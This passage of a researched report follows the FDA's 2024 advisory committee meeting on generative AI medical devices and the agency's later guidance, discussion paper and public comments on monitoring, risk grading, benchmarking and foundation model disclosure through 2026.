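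Maddox supported monitoring in principle but thought this would shut out small and rural hospitals, which have neither the data nor the staff. Their busy doctors will often accept a machine's output, as they already do with automatic electrocardiogram readings. If the requirements are too strict, he said, such a hospital will answer, "I literally can't do it," and its patients will go without the technology. The father of Melissa Clarkson, the consumer representative, died of burns after a doctor at a tiny hospital in rural Kansas delayed sending him to a burn center. She thought AI could help with such decisions even if it wasn't perfect.

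In response, Dreyer proposed sharing the cost. Medicare pays for CT and MRI scans only if the scanner is accredited, which costs facilities a few thousand dollars per machine. He expected a similar market for AI monitoring if the government required it. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo suggested using the regional exchanges that already collect hospitals' records, which would spare rural hospitals extra work. Both ideas partly address Maddox's objection, but a small hospital would still need someone to act on a warning.

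Sonja Fulmer of the FDA reminded the committee that, of the parties involved, the agency has legal authority only over device makers. Longhurst therefore proposed that Medicare make AI oversight a condition of participation for hospitals. The FDA itself can influence hospitals indirectly by requiring device makers to collect performance data, which gives the makers a reason to work with hospitals to get it.

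### Whether a doctor's correction is the truth

Dreyer wanted to monitor devices that draft radiology reports by comparing each draft with the version the radiologist signed. This would take little extra work, because radiologists produce the data when they correct the drafts. A national registry at the American College of Radiology could collect the results from many hospitals.

Elkin called a single clinician's judgment "a very poor gold standard", because when a doctor changes an AI's draft, nobody knows which of them was right. He preferred to ask ten radiologists about the same scan, or to wait until the end of the patient's care and compare the draft with the final diagnosis. Dreyer replied that his hospitals recorded 15,000 examinations a day from 500 physicians, so individual quirks would not hide a real decline. He added that it is very hard to tell whether a particular scan saved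 a patient two years later.

Dreyer's method is better for spotting possible problems than for measuring accuracy. A sudden rise in corrections is a good reason to investigate, whether the doctor or the AI turns out to be right. But comparing the AI's draft with the final report cannot reveal an error that the doctor accepts, because the two then agree. In Kottler's study, doctors accepted about 5 of every 48 serious AI errors, and only the expert panel found them. The share would probably be larger among less expert users, and Dreyer said that an intern's corrections would be of little value. Hospitals could run the automatic comparison every day and have a panel check a random sample of reports, including some that nobody edited.

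### Releasing devices in stages

Steven Posnack, a federal health technology official on the panel, asked whether software needed to go straight from review to nationwide use. He suggested a "prescale" stage, in which makers and users would assess a device while it was in use in a limited number of places. He noted that Google had kept Gmail in beta for five years. Dreyer said his hospitals' trial periods were much the same, except that they came after FDA authorization. Posnack was interested in an earlier stage.

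Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics, a firm that builds medical software and helps clients get it through FDA review, thought companies needed an incentive to monitor their devices, because young companies spend their limited money on getting authorized and put off the rest. He proposed that the FDA accept a smaller test before sale if the maker committed to continued testing afterward. Under a change control plan, the FDA could authorize the device for limited use, and the maker could then expand nationwide without another submission once it met agreed criteria.

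Shrestha also suggested that the later tests might run each night. A powerful AI model would create artificial cases based on the hospital's own data and supply the expected answers, and software would compare those with the device's output. He admitted that the technology was not quite ready. Thomas Radman of the National Institutes of Health raised the problem of false alarms from such frequent testing. If each nightly test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a device that worked perfectly would still set off about 18 a year.

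This tradeoff would bring useful devices to patients sooner but expose the first patients to more uncertainty. It is easiest to defend when there are few early sites, the device is low-risk and the FDA can stop the expansion. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, by contrast, wanted both stricter review and strong monitoring, with procedures to remove unsafe devices promptly and criminal prosecution of companies that knowingly hide harm.

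### Checking free text and hearing from patients

Dale Webster, a research director at Google, explained why monitoring is harder for generative devices. Google monitored its image-reading systems by taking random samples from each site and sending them to a central team. Such a system picks from a fixed list of answers, so a computer can count how often it agrees with experts. A generative model may write a hundred words when asked how people catch toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection. A reviewer has to consider whether the answer is correct and complete, whether it could cause harm, and whether it meets the need of the person who asked. This review still required people, so it was hard to do at scale. Webster expected that measures for the most common uses would be accepted within several years, and measures for the rest much later.

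Patients might notice errors that these checks miss, but Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, said they had nowhere to report them. They often do not know that AI played a part in their care. When software flagged several benign findings on her mammogram, she asked the imaging center for the software's output and was told, "Ma'am, we don't do that." A month later, she received a letter with instructions to get an MRI. She wanted medical records to include AI output that informs a patient's care, and she wanted a specific person or office to receive complaints.

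Radman suggested a button on the device that would let users report an error to both the maker and an independent central database. Makers would have to show in testing that users could find the button. Elkin warned that voluntary systems capture only about 8% of true cases, and he wanted devices to automatically report a random sample of their uses as well. User reports can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for, but estimating how common those errors are requires a random sample.

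Jessica Jackson, the psychologist on the committee, asked that reports distinguish faulty products from sound ones that staff had not learned to use. The maker has to fix a faulty product, but better training may solve the problem when staff don't know how to use a sound one.

### What the committee advised

The FDA's 24-hour summary lists many suggestions in response to the agency's third question, on monitoring devices after sale. Some are methods that a manufacturer or hospital could start using, while others only name something that still has to be invented.

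| Subject | The committee's suggestion | How usable it was |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Compare each site's data with the training data | A method, if the maker has the training data |
| Errors in output | Track clinicians' corrections and compare several models' outputs | A method, but it misses errors that clinicians accept or the models share |
| Early use | Release the device on a limited scale first | A method in outline, with no size, duration or pass mark |
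| Users' reports | Automate feedback and share it centrally | A method for collecting reports, with nobody named to run the system |
| Hallucinations | Detect them automatically and at scale | A need |
| People working with AI | Monitor how well the combination performs | A need |
| Patients' health | Track outcomes over the long term | A need in most places, because it requires linked records |
| Consumer AI services | Develop new tools to evaluate foundation models | A need |

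The drift check was among the most practical answers: a hospital could compare its patients' ages or its scanners' settings with those in the training data, and investigate if they began to differ. Kottler had described a version for single cases, in which the software warns the radiologist that a scan is unlike those the model was trained on. She found that more useful than a label describing the training data, which she would have no time to read. If a device is built on a foundation model, though, its maker may have only the data it used to adapt the model, so the check could make comparisons only with that data.

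Kottler had also explained a method in which smaller, cheaper models do the same task as the device and a person reviews the cases where the outputs differ. This check could run before a doctor sees the result, but it is vulnerable to the leakage between similar models that Badano had warned about the day before.

The committee recommended registries or nonprofit bodies to get performance data back to community hospitals. Radiology already had the beginnings of such a system, with common terms and a college to run it. Apurv Soni of UMass Chan Medical School said other specialties would first have to agree on their terms and data formats. The committee also endorsed change control plans as a framework for monitoring, and digital watermarks to identify AI-generated content. Radman wanted watermarks so that developers could keep AI-written text in health records out of the training data for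 later models, since it could pass on earlier models' mistakes.

For devices that send queries to consumer AI services, the committee asked makers to learn what they could about the foundation model and to reduce the uncertainty where they could not. It also advised them to define performance measures for each group of intended patients and track the results. A maker can do this without the supplier's help by testing the finished device, and the results may show that a change has harmed one group more than others. The summary contains no advice on how quickly a maker must detect a change in the outside service, or on whether doctors should keep using the device in the meantime.

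## What the FDA did with the advice, 2025 to 2026

The FDA published two documents on AI-enabled devices within seven weeks of the meeting, but both were too far along by then for the meeting to have influenced them much. In December 2024 it issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make agreed updates to a device without a new submission. The committee had endorsed these plans, but the FDA was already committed to them. The draft guidance dated from 2023, and the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington.

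In January 2025, while the docket for written comments on the November meeting was still open, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommended what makers should include in a submission and how they should manage a device over its life. The FDA also asked readers whether the draft adequately covered newer technology such as generative AI, so it evidently considered that unsettled.

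### A request for comment and a second meeting

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices, including generative ones, in actual use. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, makers mostly test such devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, and the agency noted that these tests cannot predict how a device will behave as clinical conditions change. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists topics from the request, including performance measures, data sources, events that should trigger a reassessment, and how people work with AI.

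The request set no new requirements. It closely resembles the third question the committee had answered, but Robert Califf had made the same complaint about testing before the committee gave any advice, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the committee influenced the request.

The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, so the FDA had evidently renewed it beyond its first two years. MedTech Dive reported that experts at the meeting were worried about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for support, and William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Agnew was concerned about people who use consumer AI services directly, whereas in 2024 the FDA had asked about medical devices that send queries to those services.

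### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. Of everything the agency did in these two years, this paper is the most clearly connected to the 2024 meeting. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cites the meeting in the paper as its origin. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) also dates the agency's work on a framework to November 2024.

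Innolitics, Yujan Shrestha's firm, has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its account is useful because it quotes the paper at length. Its suggestion that Shrestha anticipated much of the paper calls for more caution, because other speakers in 2024 raised several of the same ideas.

The FDA presented the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. It took no position on whether its existing legal authority covers the approaches in the paper. Many companies had expected draft guidance by then, and Covington warned that formal policy could still be months or years away. The FDA had moved slowly on AI before. It published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

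### A grid for risk

The FDA suggested judging each generative function on two scales. One concerns what the software does:

1. It gives information without directing an action, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
2. It gives information that directs an action, such as advice to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action while a clinician supervises.
4. It acts entirely on its own.

The other scale rates the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compared the grid to ISO 14971, a standard for managing device risk that considers the probability and severity of harm. People have less chance to catch software's mistakes when it acts more independently.

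A chatbot that tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department belongs at the second level because it directs what the patient does next, even though it only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its level, since the FDA would judge the substance of the advice. The chatbot belongs near the severe end of the other scale because false reassurance could leave a heart attack untreated, and most patients cannot check the answer. A chatbot that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy also directs an action, but a mistake would be much less serious.

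The FDA also counts needless escalation as a harm, so sending everyone to the emergency department would not make the chest pain chatbot safe. The agency would also look at realistic conversations from start to finish, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into instructions. Looking at whole conversations partly addresses the FDA's 2024 concern about products that go beyond their stated purpose.

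The grid is a way to follow the committee's advice to demand more evidence for riskier devices, but it assumes that a supervising clinician makes software safer. Several speakers in 2024 doubted that busy clinicians check AI output closely. If they are right, some supervised devices are riskier than their place on the grid suggests.

Covington also pointed out that the FDA did not explain which generative functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III. A maker could therefore place its product on the grid with confidence and still not know which review route it faces.

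### Testing a device the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA proposed to adapt the way doctors are assessed to generative AI devices. Doctors take examinations, practice under supervision and face further assessment later. Nobody tests them on every case they might meet, and a maker likewise cannot test a generative device on every possible input. Thomas Radman and Keith Dreyer had mentioned a similar proposal from Bakul Patel in 2024, and the agency cites a 2026 article by Patel and David Blumenthal among its sources. The committee had not recommended the idea.

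The assessment before sale would begin with benchmarking, which means running large numbers of tests outside the clinic. The maker would test the finished device as users will receive it, rather than the foundation model alone. Michael Schlosser of HCA Healthcare had asked for something similar when he urged regulators to evaluate whole systems, although he wanted to include the users as well. The FDA listed ten elements to test, in four groups:

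| Group | What the tests would examine | Closest point from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within scope when a user tries to manipulate the device, and admitting uncertainty | Stress tests |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge of current guidelines, questioning the patient, calculating doses, and communicating clearly | Pranav Rajpurkar's criticism of exam questions that supply the whole case |
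| Generalizability | Repeated runs, reworded questions, long conversations, and results across dialects and levels of literacy | Reports on repeatability and on results by population |
| Agents | Planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step | Little direct advice |

A device would also fail part of the safety testing if it refused too many legitimate requests. Otherwise, a maker could reduce dangerous answers by making the device answer very little.

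The FDA was open to using a language model as the grader, provided it was as independent of the device maker and the model developer as a human expert would have to be. Aldo Badano warned in 2024 about evaluators that share a device's mistakes, which is a good reason for that condition. The agency also recognized that public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, become so easy that they no longer separate good models from mediocre ones, or fail to represent real patients.

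The second part is clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigor:

1. Run the device on information from past patients.
2. Run it in a clinic but hide its output from the people giving care, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Test it on actors trained to play patients.
4. Ask clinicians to judge its output on real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

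Some devices would not need a prospective study. When a question has no single correct answer, a maker might compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. Either comparison would need to cover worst cases as well as averages, as Rajpurkar had advised in 2024.

Lenz thought that benchmarking and clinical confirmation were essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz's more basic criticism was that the FDA had not explained how to write design requirements for a device whose output varies. Makers derive their pass marks from those requirements. The committee had left much the same gap when it asked makers to report hallucinations without naming an acceptable rate.

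### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterward

The FDA asked whether it should accept greater uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker did more monitoring afterward. Shrestha had proposed this in 2024, and Noah Zimmerman of Tempus AI had suggested something similar. The committee had wanted a monitoring plan in each submission but had not recommended accepting weaker evidence in exchange.

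The FDA suggested that a maker could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, watch for drift and have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases. This review could find errors that a doctor had accepted, which Dreyer's comparison of AI drafts with signed reports would miss. The agency also asked whether AI agents could do some of the supervision.

Innolitics argued strongly for relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterward. It said that a study before sale tests one version of a device on one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a young company. Monitoring, it said, can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Monitoring can do that, but only after the device has reached patients, so the trade is easier to accept for a device whose errors do limited harm than for the chest pain chatbot.

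It also depends on whether the FDA can make companies keep their side of the bargain. Lenz thought the agency might need new legal authority to carry out the ideas for monitoring devices after sale. The FDA can already require a monitoring plan for at least some devices, as it does in the special controls on sepsis software. Lenz added that the agency had offered a similar bargain in earlier guidance for other devices but had been reluctant to adopt it in practice.

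The FDA has begun a small pilot, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, in which companies collect data from real use while exempt from the requirement for premarket authorization. MedTech Dive reported that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot resembles the "prescale" stage that Steven Posnack suggested to the committee, though his suggestion may not have led to it.

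### Foundation models and agents

In 2024 the committee had asked device makers for details of their foundation models only "to the extent possible". The FDA now proposed letting model developers give these details directly to the agency in a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File.

The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its results for different patient groups. The FDA would keep the contents confidential, and a device maker could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA the capsule's ingredients without revealing them to the drug company. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still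 have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

Such a file would help reviewers more than device makers, who might never see the contents and so could still struggle to trace a bias to its source. It could help device makers directly if it included a commitment to announce updates, which is on the FDA's list. The agency separately asked what contracts and technical controls would let a device maker detect and respond to a change in someone else's model. The scheme's main weakness is that it is voluntary. The FDA acknowledged that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asked what would make the files useful.

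The FDA also asked about agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps or use outside software. It did not propose separate rules for them. Some agents, such as those that only handle documentation or outreach, may not be devices. For those that are, the agency asked whether makers should do additional testing and oversight. The committee's advice had barely mentioned agents, so this part of the paper reflects changes in the technology since 2024 more than that advice.

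In their accounts of the paper, Innolitics, Covington and Lenz do not mention several of the committee's recommendations, including a central database of errors, disclosure to patients that a generative device contributed to their care, watermarks on AI-generated content, and registries to return performance data to community hospitals. The FDA's lack of authority over hospitals may explain why registries are absent. It explains the absence of disclosure less well, because the agency already regulates what makers put on a device's label.

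### What the comments disputed

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) says that patients, health care providers and device companies all commented.

In a dispute over responsibility, provider groups urged the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

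Business groups were more worried about the consequences of getting the rules wrong. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two-scale grid but wanted the FDA to refine it. It warned that rules that were too strict or too loose could delay patients' access, discourage investment or let other countries take the lead in medical AI. It also wanted clinician oversight to be central to the design of the rules.

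Those positions conflict when a clinician misses an AI error. A maker that relies on a doctor's supervision to lower its device's risk rating has a reason to blame the doctor when supervision fails. The providers' argument is persuasive for faults that a doctor cannot practically detect, such as an unannounced change in the foundation model. It is less persuasive when a hospital uses a device outside its instructions or skips the training.

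The other dispute was about which products the FDA should regulate. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even those not marketed for health. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA not to apply the framework to software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Because that definition depends on intended use, Gil Abinader's proposal would probably require a different law or a different regulator.

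People outside industry agreed more on monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's attention to it and said current standards were too loose. She thought vendors should keep their products working well, but in her experience this was "not always happening".

### Whether the FDA has authorized a generative device

In September 2026, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the federal health department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no GenAI-enabled devices. A few generative products had received breakthrough designation, which gives developers of promising devices more help and faster attention from reviewers but does not permit sales. They included tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, from Aidoc and from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, Nina Kottler's employer.

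A June 2026 announcement by UpDoc appears to contradict this. The company described its product as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA (2025) had cleared an UpDoc app for patients with type 2 diabetes on 23 December 2025, through the 510(k) route. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take.

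UpDoc's language model apparently does not choose the insulin dose. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, it handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan the patient's clinician has set. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model. The FDA's 2024 definition of a GenAI-enabled device requires generative AI to be integral to the device's output or function. The agency may have regarded UpDoc's conversational part as only another way to enter data, which would reconcile the clearance with Davis Jamison's statement, but it has not said so publicly.

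The clearance also shows how a maker might avoid the 510(k) problem that the FDA described in 2024. UpDoc compared its app with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with the same intended use. Although UpDoc had added voice and chat, the FDA accepted the comparison based on software testing and usability studies, without a clinical study. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) attributes this to the app's narrow purpose and fixed dosing rules.

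This design still allows a dangerous mistake. If a patient says "one fifty" and the software records a blood sugar of 115, the algorithm may correctly calculate a dose for the wrong number. The app's change control plan covers new insulin products, dosing features, languages and ways to enter data, and requires the dosing logic to remain fixed. The changes the FDA lists do not include replacing the language model.

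Other companies have stayed outside FDA review. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that offers wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies were focusing on administrative and similar tools until the FDA clarified its requirements, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

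Davis Jamison said the discussion paper would inform future guidance, but gave no date. The device center's list of guidance in development for that fiscal year included a document on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices. When MedTech Dive asked whether the FDA was writing a specific policy on generative AI in mental health, the health department did not answer directly.
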